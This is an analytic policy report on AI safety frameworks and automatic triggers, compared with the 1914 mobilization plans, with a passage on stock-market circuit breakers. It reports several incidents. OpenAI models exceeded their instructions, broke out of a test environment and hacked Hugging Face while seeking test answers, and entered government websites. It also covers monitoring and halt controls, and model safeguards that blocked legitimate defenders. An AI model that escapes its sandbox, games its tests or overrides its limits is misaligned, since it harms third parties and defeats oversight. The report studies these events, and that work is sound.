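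Karnofsky does not rule out a unilateral pause. He says he has a private document on the circumstances that would call for one, but doubts he could turn it into a reliable rule, because so much depends on the political climate and on who would find the evidence convincing. He also did not want to wait until a threshold was imminent and then use the policy's escape clause. Rivals would learn that a company can scrap its commitments as soon as they become inconvenient, and he did not expect the announcement to alarm anybody.

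Anthropic gave similar reasons in its own announcement on 24 February 2026, and added that the political climate had turned against regulation. It said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3, and wishes it had happened much faster. If his account is right, the old policy was rigid even though it never forced a pause, because for a year the company planned its safety work around requirements that Karnofsky, who was advising it on the policy, considered harmful. His account is the main evidence for this, and nobody outside the company can check how strong the pressure was or whether it affected any particular verdict.

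### The dispute over broken promises

Many people thought Anthropic had broken its word. Besides urging the LessWrong commenter to hold the company to the RSP, Anthropic employees had reportedly said that it aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't. The commenter objected at the time that this goal was unachievable and that Anthropic would have to either wreck itself or change its commitments. Employees dismissed the objection, sometimes telling the commenter to defer to the company's security experts. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, also criticized the rewrite as a broken promise.

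The commenter and Karnofsky largely agree that the old security goals were unrealistic. Karnofsky sees a company correcting design flaws in its first attempt, but the commenter objects that outsiders had relied on a promise Anthropic should have known it couldn't keep, and that some had softened their criticism of the company because of it. The commenter has the better case on this point, because a company that uses a promise to answer its critics owes them a better explanation than that the text allowed changes.

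In their GovAI analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund cautiously favored version 3 after a "rather negative" first reaction. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, which would let other developers overtake it. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the overall danger. Or it could drop the commitment openly and offer something else in return, the option they preferred.

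They also show that the old commitment was weaker than many people believed. The first policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as when a reckless developer was on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was considerably broader, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. With several companies close to the frontier, that condition would probably have been easy to meet.

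Williams and Freund still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Releasing one despite a promise to pause would have caused a scandal and perhaps brought in regulators. They don't expect the same reaction if the company admits the danger in a risk report and explains why it is going ahead. They worry that other developers will weaken their own policies without adding transparency. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports.

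In their view, Anthropic could have promised more by itself, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it deployed models above a certain level of capability. Karnofsky's argument against unilateral pauses doesn't apply to such promises, because they are achievable and would not have given rivals a lead. His point about distorted judgment also leaves open who should decide whether a threshold has been crossed. If executives are reluctant to declare it crossed because the consequences would hurt the company, the company can soften the consequences, as Anthropic did, or let somebody else decide. Karnofsky wants outside reviewers, but version 3 requires them only in narrow circumstances. He explains that the idea is untested, that an unreasonable reviewer could seriously harm the company, and that qualified people without ties to Anthropic are hard to find.

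Within nine months of the rewrite, in November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. The new policy did not require it to stop anything. Under the old one, a similar declaration would have meant protecting against state-backed thieves, pausing, or using the escape clause. Karnofsky would probably say that the company would have been slower to make the declaration under the old policy. His critics could reply that Anthropic had made its promise for exactly this situation.

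Eight days after that declaration, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cited the February decision to drop the commitment to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

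The statement shows how much trust Anthropic had lost, though the rewrite was only one of the signers' complaints. It is weaker evidence that version 3 made the company more dangerous. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so it is unlikely that they all wanted Anthropic to pause.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI kept its requirement to halt and was the first of the two companies to stop training. It paused twice, both times in response to incidents in which its AI models had gone beyond their instructions and interfered with other organizations' systems. At about the same time, it was deciding whether a new model called Astra had crossed the company's highest threshold for hacking. The order of these events matters for working out which of them the written policy caused, but news reports tended to treat them as a single event.

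| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Began restricting research after the first incident, and paused some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and said it would change its framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back |
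| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was at the Critical level |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 28 September | Delayed the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra |

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for hacking if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" that Astra met this standard.

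OpenAI then spent more than three weeks checking whether Astra met the threshold. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of hacking ability, but it might have seen some of the answers during training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious software flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected web browser and operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded from this evidence that Astra met the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Most of the coverage in August described Astra as a model that might have met the threshold, which was correct at the time.

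### Did the framework require the pauses?

The partial pause of 7 August comes closest to a response that the framework required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework. OpenAI acted before it was sure that the halt rule for Critical models applied, which was more cautious than the text required. But it paused only the activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls it announced.

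OpenAI could defend this by reading the rule literally, as requiring only that safeguards be specified, since it announced new controls on the same day as its finding. Someone who read the rule as stopping work on a Critical model until the protections are in place might say the company had broken it. On 18 August, some Astra training and testing was going ahead under the new controls, while a significant number of other projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. A complete halt would have stopped that work too, including research needed to make the model safe enough to release, so the looser reading was probably also safer.

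The two-week pause had a different origin. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both the first incident and the findings about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Two weeks later, the company's *Path to Astra* said that the pause came after the incident and was meant to strengthen its training systems. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates that first halt to July, before the company had reached any conclusion about Astra. If that is right, OpenAI improvised the pause. The pause covered some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results.

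The framework could not have triggered this pause, because OpenAI had never placed a model at the Critical level before Astra, and Astra was not involved in the first incident. OpenAI had foreseen part of the danger. Its framework warned that a model with hacking ability at the lower High level might get around the company's technical safeguards if it could also work independently for long periods. But the matching requirement applied to large-scale use of a model inside the company, and OpenAI did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible for the first incident, because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

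The September pause was improvised too. Condon reports that OpenAI decided to pause within hours of disclosing further incidents on 25 September, whereas OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September. Either way, no model had just crossed a new threshold. OpenAI had already decided that Astra was at the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

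That exit condition left the decision to resume training to OpenAI's judgment. This made the pause easy to end, and training resumed after less than two weeks. By November, OpenAI was running its most advanced training without live internet access and had a central system that could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These are concrete improvements, but OpenAI had not said in advance what "additional safeguards" meant, so nobody outside the company could tell on 1 October whether it had met its condition.

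The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was also a matter of judgment. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against the model's unauthorized behavior. Jain called the bar extremely high but gave no figure for it.

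### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development* that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research," but it gave no figure for the cost. Besides the two-week pause, it held back its largest planned training run in August, and some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September. Automated systems now check what its most capable models do while they train and while the company tests them. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the computing power used to run the monitored models. Monitoring must take a smaller share of OpenAI's total computing power, since not all of that power goes to running monitored models. Constantin's description of it as a fifth of "the machine" therefore makes the share sound larger than it is.

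OpenAI delayed Astra itself only briefly, releasing it 27 days after announcing that it might be at the Critical level. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of hacking requests that used jailbreaks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past the model's training, so OpenAI added separate classifiers and monitoring. In another test, based on the first incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. But OpenAI also suspected that its models were getting better at one thing while its old tests became outdated, as with the public hacking test, so a perfect result on its own test deserves some caution.

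Some of the burden fell on people who defend computer systems. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, and warned that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate security work. A stricter response would have kept the model from defenders for longer.

### Rewriting the framework

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's decision to replace its framework was connected to models approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that covered training as well as release and reflected future models' abilities and the settings in which they work.

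Like Anthropic, OpenAI began to replace its policy at about the point where the highest thresholds stopped being hypothetical, but it tightened its practice before rewriting the document. In August it began to require stronger evidence that its models were well behaved throughout training. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, it also required safety cases, and a review before a model moved from research to use by staff and then to release. Without the finished policy, outsiders know roughly what OpenAI does now but not what it has promised to do next time.

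### Did pausing work?

OpenAI's pauses are also a partial test of Karnofsky's prediction that a company that stopped alone would look foolish and encourage its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the first pause as what the company had always said it would do if its models' abilities outran its safety work. Axios noted that this reversed the companies' roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been more cautious. Anthropic did not follow suit. It had said four days before OpenAI disclosed its pause that its own most capable models would not need one if the safeguards in its risk report were followed.

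Condon reports that by late September lawmakers and technical experts were pressing the companies to slow down, and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had also called for a slowdown. President Trump still said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes." Few people seem to have thought OpenAI deluded for stopping. Stopping briefly didn't ruin the company either, since it released its most capable model within weeks of the first pause.

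This counts against the idea that no leading company can risk stopping alone, but only for pauses of about two weeks. Karnofsky was mainly worried about pauses that might last for years. OpenAI also didn't have to persuade anyone of a danger that only its own tests had detected, because its models had already caused public incidents. Karnofsky did not expect Anthropic to have that advantage.

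## Where does the comparison with 1914 hold, and where does it fail?

The mobilization plans of 1914 were dangerous because several conditions held at once. An AI policy can meet only some of them, so it makes sense to test each one separately. This report draws the comparison itself, using historians' findings about July 1914 and the AI policies in force in December 2026.

| Condition | July 1914 | AI companies' policies |
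|---|---|---|
| The trigger can fire on ambiguous evidence | Berlin knew that Russia was mobilizing, but not what Russia intended | Tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold |
| The response has no middle steps | Germany had one current plan, which began with France | Mostly added safeguards, though OpenAI's policy has a full halt |
| The response is hard to reverse | Turning the trains around would have disorganized the army | OpenAI ended its pauses within about two weeks, but deleting a model is permanent |
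| The response threatens others | One army's head start endangered its neighbors | A pause endangers no rival |
| The deciders don't know the plan's details | Russian ministers didn't know what a partial mobilization would obstruct | Executives know their own policies, but officials may not |
| The parties cannot talk in time | Rival leaders had no regular place to meet | Companies can talk, and the US and China are setting up a channel |

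Ambiguous evidence is a bigger problem for AI companies than it was for the governments of 1914. By 31 July, the German government knew that Russia had ordered general mobilization, and only had to guess why. An AI company may not know whether its model has a dangerous ability, even after months of testing.

OpenAI's written policy calls for a halt with no intermediate steps. In August 2026 the company improvised some, stopping only the work on its Astra model that fell short of new security controls. Moltke could not improvise in this way, because any other deployment needed its own railway timetables. An AI developer can stop one training job and leave the rest running, and because developers save copies of a model as they train it, they can resume from roughly where they stopped. A gap in an AI plan is therefore easier to repair during a crisis than a gap in a railway plan, provided somebody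 has the authority to do so.

AI executives also know their policies far better than the Russian ministers knew their army's plans. But in a serious crisis, other people would help decide what to do. A president who told Anthropic to follow its safety policy might expect the company to stop training, although the current text rarely requires that. Even Anthropic's staff disagreed about what its 2025 security standard required. Officials who expect to have a say should find out beforehand what each policy would require.

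### Why a pause is not a mobilization

The comparison fails most clearly in how the response affects others. Mobilization prepared an army to attack, whatever its government intended, whereas most responses in AI policies restrict the developer's own activities. A rival has little reason to fear a competitor that has stopped, and no need to act first.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how governments can make promises that their adversaries believe. They give mobilization as an example of a costly signal, an action that requires enough sacrifice to show how much a government cares about the outcome. Mobilization also threatens the adversary, because it puts the government in a better position to win if war comes. A pause requires sacrifice too, so it can show that a company takes a danger seriously, but it doesn't threaten rivals because it leaves the company in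 a worse position to win the race.

False alarms have different consequences in the two cases. In 1914, one government's alarm gave the next government a real reason for alarm. If an AI company pauses because of a faulty test, its rivals may check their own models, pause as well, or ignore it. The company loses some weeks, but its mistake doesn't push anyone else into an attack.

Germany's mobilization plan committed it to a step it could not undo, because the attack on Liège had to follow mobilization almost at once. An if-then AI policy more often postpones irreversible steps. Nobody can recall the weights of an open model once people have downloaded them, and a developer that loses control of a highly capable system may never regain it. Following the policy when the evidence is unclear therefore usually keeps options open.

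### When holding back does harm

Restraint can still be the wrong choice if it lets a careless developer take the lead, as METR feared in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he wants the industry to slow down, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible.

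Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that a model crossing a danger threshold would ever lead the major powers to pause together. Hacking and autonomous operation are exactly the abilities that armed forces want. Without a way to verify a treaty, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue too.

The effect of a pause depends on its length and on the size of the lead. A developer 13 weeks ahead of a careless rival could take six two-week pauses and still be a week ahead, even if the rival never slowed down. Continuing without a pause doesn't reliably protect the lead. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that a country that is behind may be able to steal unsecured model weights even late in the race. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, means AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically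 important field.) If so, a pause to fix security could save more of the lead than it uses up.

Amodei's argument is also weaker when the nearest rival is another American company under the same laws. And he runs a business that would lose money by stopping, although he says it has given up revenue and some of its lead for its mission.

That leaves one bad case, in which the lead is narrow, the pause is long, and the closest rival is careless. Requiring a pause there could make a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's promises to delay mostly avoid this case. OpenAI's promise to halt might not avoid it if the company could not collect the evidence about its rival that its competitor clause requires.

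Restrictions on AI models can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) reports that they were looking for the answers to the tests they were taking. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the intrusion with leading AI models run by other companies. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code, because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and complained that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy."

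In this case, a safeguard hindered the defenders. Withdrawing a model would cause defenders the same problem on a larger scale. Sherman's own concern is with governments. If the United States had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the models that refused to help.

The best answer is for developers to approve trusted defenders in advance and give them a less restricted version of the model, because a developer can hardly verify anyone's identity during an attack. The case is also a poor argument for less restraint overall. Hugging Face needed help only because OpenAI had failed to contain its own models, and another company's open model was good enough for the job. Open models may not be enough for the next defender if attackers are using a much better one.

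### How competitor clauses could loosen standards

The situation most resembles 1914 when triggers interlock, which competitor clauses can cause. OpenAI's clause lets it relax its requirements when a rival is careless, as long as it stays more protective than that rival. If three developers have such a clause and the least careful one cuts its safeguards, the second can cut its own to slightly above that level, and the third to slightly above the second. All three could end up close to the worst standard in the industry, even though each followed its policy.

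OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This limits each change, but small increases can add up. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year, and each company regards a rise of one-fifth as too small to matter. After five such increases, the chance is about 2.5 percent a year (1 × 1.2⁵). Companies could prevent this by measuring every change against the same starting level instead of the level their rivals have just created.

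Something similar has happened with rules on military use, though without a formal clause. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 but kept a ban on weapons. That November, Meta made its Llama models available to US defense agencies through partners, although its public rules still prohibited military use. In February 2025, Google removed its pledges not to work on weapons or on surveillance that violates international norms. Meta and Google both justified their moves by citing global competition over AI.

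The sequence is consistent with one company's retreat making the next one easier, but doesn't prove that it did. All these companies faced the same customer with a large budget, so each might have changed its rules even if the others hadn't. Erskine and Miller suspect commercial motives behind the talk of a race. The changes also took 13 months, whereas the decisive orders of 1914 came within a week. OpenAI's clause should also take time to invoke, given the evidence it requires. Loosening rules in this way is a serious problem, but employees, journalists and governments have time to object.

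Interlocking triggers can also push companies toward stronger safeguards. Anthropic has promised that in some circumstances it will delay until its safeguards match those of its competitors, so one company's improvement can oblige another to improve. Amodei describes an informal version. When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done this, other companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible wherever companies compete for the same few researchers.

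### Sabotage as an if-then policy

Governments could make much more dangerous commitments than companies have. A paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describes "mutual assured AI malfunction," or MAIM, a form of deterrence modeled on the nuclear standoff. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that built superintelligence would be a mortal threat to its rivals, because it could either lose control of the system and endanger everyone or keep control and dominate them. They also think that large AI projects are easy to spy on and damage, and hard to protect. A government that understood this would expect sabotage and would not start the race. They believe that this deterrence largely exists already, but that governments must work to keep it stable.

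Their example of an escalation ladder runs from spying to open conflict:

| Level | What a state might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read an AI developer's internal messages, or spy on its staff and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Steal model weights, secretly degrade training, or make chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Delete code, or launch cyberattacks on data centers and power plants |
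| Physical attack | Strike data centers or the power plants that supply them |
| Broader hostilities | Attack many data centers, or threaten targets unrelated to AI |

This is an if-then policy in which the response is an attack, so the main reassurance about company policies no longer applies. It is still safer than the plans of 1914 in one respect, because it lets a government take intermediate steps that Germany and Russia lacked, such as disrupting a training run without bombing anything.

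But actions on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder are poor signals. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to know the ladder and the other's readiness to use it, so that nobody misreads an act of sabotage. Yet they also recommend cyberattacks that leave few traces, and observe that the unpredictability of training makes sabotage easier to hide. A victim that blames a software bug won't know it has been warned, and a developer with an ordinary run of faulty chips might conclude that a foreign state had attacked it. Russia's secret preparations in July 1914 had a similar weakness, since they alarmed the Germans without making clear what Russia wanted.

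The AI company precaution that most resembles a mobilization is securing model weights, which safety frameworks require but a rival could see as a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues favor security against terrorists, but argue that trying to keep out a superpower would take years, drive away foreign researchers and raise the risk of escalation. They add that even rumors of fortified data centers could make a rival fear a coming bid for dominance. A company that moved a model to an isolated site to follow its safety policy might raise the same fear.

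### Can rivals see each other's progress?

Sabotage on these terms requires a government to know how close its rival is to a breakthrough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments will often get this wrong. The easiest things to count, such as chips and data centers, can be misleading. Washington might see China stockpiling chips and prepare to sabotage a breakthrough when China is only building a national cloud-computing service. It might also miss a new algorithm that needs few chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that cost much less to build than its American counterparts.

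Progress may also come too suddenly for intelligence agencies to follow, and at least a dozen American laboratories work on advanced models, often at several sites. Spying more intensively would help, but a rival may take it for an attempt to steal the technology. In the worst case, each government expects a strike from the other as soon as it looks close to success, so each has a reason to strike first. Van Evera described the same pressure on the generals of 1914, who believed that moving late could lose the war.

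Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate some of this and propose inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from data centers that only serve consumers. They hope that AI systems could eventually check a rival's code without revealing its secrets. They would also put large data centers far from cities, so an attack would kill fewer people. AI Frontiers answers that verification by AI doesn't exist yet and may arrive too late.

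In a survey of the debate, Delaney offers two more defenses, drawing partly on a later reply to critics by Hendrycks and Khoja. The first is that a threat can deter without an exact red line. Russia doesn't know exactly what its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot one down, but it is more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. The second is that a state can show where its limits are by starting with small attacks and leaving time to negotiate.

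Both defenses rely on the government's discretion to decide how far to go as events unfold. They are good reasons not to turn the ladder into a fixed timetable. They do less to answer the objection about false alarms, since a state that misjudges a rival's progress will communicate its limits by attacking a harmless project.

Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that China would then sabotage American AI enough to delay it by six months or more, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The figures are one researcher's judgment, but they show how much the theory depends on several governments reacting as predicted. The remaining 75 percent includes futures in which China never attacks and others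 in which it attacks and the United States escalates.

### A chain of reasonable steps

A hypothetical case shows how company policies and government plans could interlock.

1. An American developer concludes that its newest model could soon do most of its research. Following its policy, it announces that it has reached a threshold, tightens security and moves the work to an isolated data center.
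2. Chinese intelligence loses its usual view of the project just as the company says that research is about to speed up. China's government has decided in advance to disrupt any project that gets this far, and secretly makes the data center's chips fail.
3. The developer traces some of the failures to an intruder. The US government has publicly promised to answer sabotage, so it launches a cyberattack on a Chinese data center that it believes is training a rival model.
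4. That data center also handles payments, which stop working in several cities. China sees an attack on its economy and responds by disabling an American power plant.
5. A second American developer confirms that a Chinese competitor has weak safeguards. It uses its competitor clause to relax its own and keeps working through the crisis, which convinces Beijing that the United States was racing all along.

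Nobody in this story wanted a conflict, and the first step was a precaution. Published company policies contain something like steps 1 and 5, but the government plans are invented. The chain also depends on every government choosing the more alarming interpretation and acting on it. If each of the four steps after the announcement had an even chance of following, the announcement would lead to the whole chain one time in sixteen. The true odds could be higher, since a government that has already been attacked is more likely to assume the worst.

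The escalation is easiest to stop before step 2. The American government could tell Beijing in advance why it was making the move, or let an inspector confirm what the isolated data center was for. China could ask questions or keep spying instead of starting sabotage. By step 4, both governments have damage to answer for and publics demanding a response. Automation would remove some of the remaining chances to stop. Erskine and Miller warn that automated responses to cyberattacks could start a conflict that no leader had chosen.

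### Promises that reassure and promises that backfire

A government might try to prevent this by promising never to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make such a promise believable. One method, "tying hands," works like the bet in Schelling's house example, because a government that makes a public pledge loses reputation if it breaks it.

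The penalty for breaking a promise may be far too small to deter a government. Suppose a government would lose 10 units of reputation by breaking its word and gain the equivalent of 100 by dominating its rivals. An aggressive government would still make the promise, wait until its AI was powerful enough, and then break it. Since peaceful and aggressive governments would both make the promise, a rival learns little from it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, because a penalty that matters today may be trivial to a country that AI has made much stronger. Voters also might not punish a leader for deceiving a foreign adversary, especially if their own country gained.

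Leaders and their aims also change. An adversary might trust the current president and still worry about the next one, or about what overwhelming power would do to either of them. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Stokey gave a similar reason for restraining future governments with rules, but here the people who need convincing are foreigners who cannot enforce the rules.

Patell and Guest think promises could still help. An adversary will probably be unsure whether AI can bring such dominance, whether the United States will achieve it, and whether the United States would abuse it. A promise then needs only to lower the adversary's fear enough to make a preventive war unattractive, perhaps only for a few years. They also consider a stronger option, "foreclosure guarantees," which are actions that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to abuse its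 advantage.

In Delaney's example, the United States would require its AI models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a new AI without the same restriction. This might be the most believable promise available, because later leaders could not simply change their minds. But it would also be extremely rigid. If the drafters had made a mistake, such as defining "foreign government" in a way that protected a group of coup plotters, the AI would resist people trying to correct the mistake.

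Threats can backfire too. Delaney notes that a promise of severe retaliation could deter China from sabotaging American AI. But if China attacked anyway, or if American officials wrongly blamed it for an accident, the United States would have to escalate or admit it had been bluffing. This problem extends to private companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers viewed the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose program had beaten the best human Go players, as an extension of American state power. Beijing may therefore treat a company's announcement about its own threshold as information about the American government.

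### The US-China incident hotline

In September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the White House announcement as referring to "SI incidents," after President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence," and the announcement from China's State Council as referring to "AI incidents." They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026).

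The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the related talks were meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A hotline is compatible with that position because it doesn't require either country to slow down.

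There is a good case for one. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation, leaving the other government only minutes to decide whether it was under attack. Less dramatic confusion is already possible. OpenAI has said that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records, and Australia is a US ally. If a model entered a Chinese military network in the same way, Beijing would urgently need to know that no government had sent it.

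The Cold War offers two precedents. According to a Lawfare article that argues for an AI hotline, Washington and Moscow agreed on their own hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. In 1987 they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which still operate around the clock. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks with a Bilateral Communication Channel?*, considers these centers a useful model if a US-China channel avoids their limitations.

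A fast line doesn't help much if the two sides understand a message differently, as the Kaiser and King George V found on 1 August 1914. The AI channel could have the same problem. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), as of 17 November the governments had not said publicly who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical event for an attack.

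Governments may also hear about an incident too late to warn anyone. A company's engineers will often be the first to notice it, and even California's shortest reporting deadline gives a developer a day to report. For a hotline to help with decisions that take minutes, companies would have to alert Washington much faster.

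## What have automatic triggers done in finance, public health and nuclear warning?

AI companies have only a few years' experience with triggers, and outsiders can check little of it. Stock exchanges, bank supervisors, health agencies and air defense commands have used triggers for decades, and official inquiries have examined many of the results. People remember the four cases here because a trigger misfired, came too late or nearly caused a disaster, so the cases can show how triggers fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

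### China's circuit breaker of January 2016

A circuit breaker stops trading on a stock exchange when prices move by a set amount, to give frightened investors time to think. China adopted one after the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, crashed 45 percent between June and August 2015. From 1 January 2016, a 5 percent move in the index from the previous day's close would halt the whole market for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move would end trading for the day.

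Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that on 4 January, the first day of trading, the index hit the 5 percent limit at 1:12 p.m. and the 7 percent limit at 1:33, less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it hit the first limit at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58, so investors could trade for only about 13 minutes that day. Regulators suspended the rule from 8 January. The market lost more than a tenth of its value in the four trading days the rule was in force.

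Many commentators blamed the breaker itself. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam had described this danger, known as the magnet effect, in 1994. Suppose many investors each need to sell ten shares by the end of the day. Normally they would sell five now and five later, to avoid pushing the price down. But if the index has fallen 4 percent and a halt looks likely, they sell all ten at once in case they can't sell later. That doubles the immediate selling, which drives the index to the limit and causes the halt they feared.

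Jian and colleagues looked for this effect in second-by-second prices of Chinese stock index futures, which are contracts to buy or sell an index at a later date. As the index approached a limit, the chance of a further fall and ordinary volatility stayed about the same, but sudden price jumps, especially downward ones, became significantly more likely. In a period without a breaker, when the index fell far enough to have triggered one, its distance from the 5 percent mark made no significant difference to the number of jumps.

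*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) finds a stronger effect. In its model, volatility rises steeply as the market approaches a halt, which makes the halt more likely, and the paper's data support this. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Jian and colleagues removed jumps from their measure of volatility before testing it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues) examines the two January days and finds that the halts failed to stabilize the market and delayed the process by which trading reveals what shares are worth.

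However, four days provide little evidence, and investors also had other worries. China's central bank set a weaker exchange rate for the yuan on 7 January, and a ban on share sales by large investors was due to expire the next day. Jian and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they write that no major economic news came out while the breaker was in force. Prices would probably have fallen without it, though perhaps more slowly.

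### Why the American breakers did better

The United States had already made a similar mistake. After the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent in one day in October 1987, American exchanges introduced rules to halt trading if it fell by 250 or 400 points, which were then about 12 and 19 percent. As share prices rose, these limits became smaller percentages of the index. The exchanges raised them to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but they were still too low.

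On 27 October 1997, a fall of only 4.5 percent in the Dow halted trading for half an hour. The index hit the second limit 24 minutes after trading resumed, and the market closed until the next morning because it was late in the day. Officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, found little evidence of the shortage of buyers that would have justified a halt. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) adds that investors may have sold more after the first halt because the limits were low and close together, and because hitting the second would close the market.

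In April 1998, US stock exchanges switched their thresholds for trading halts from points to percentages, setting them at falls of 10, 20 and 30 percent. These proved too high in May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9 percent and recovered within minutes without triggering a halt. The current thresholds date from 2012.

| | First halt | Second halt | Close for the day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
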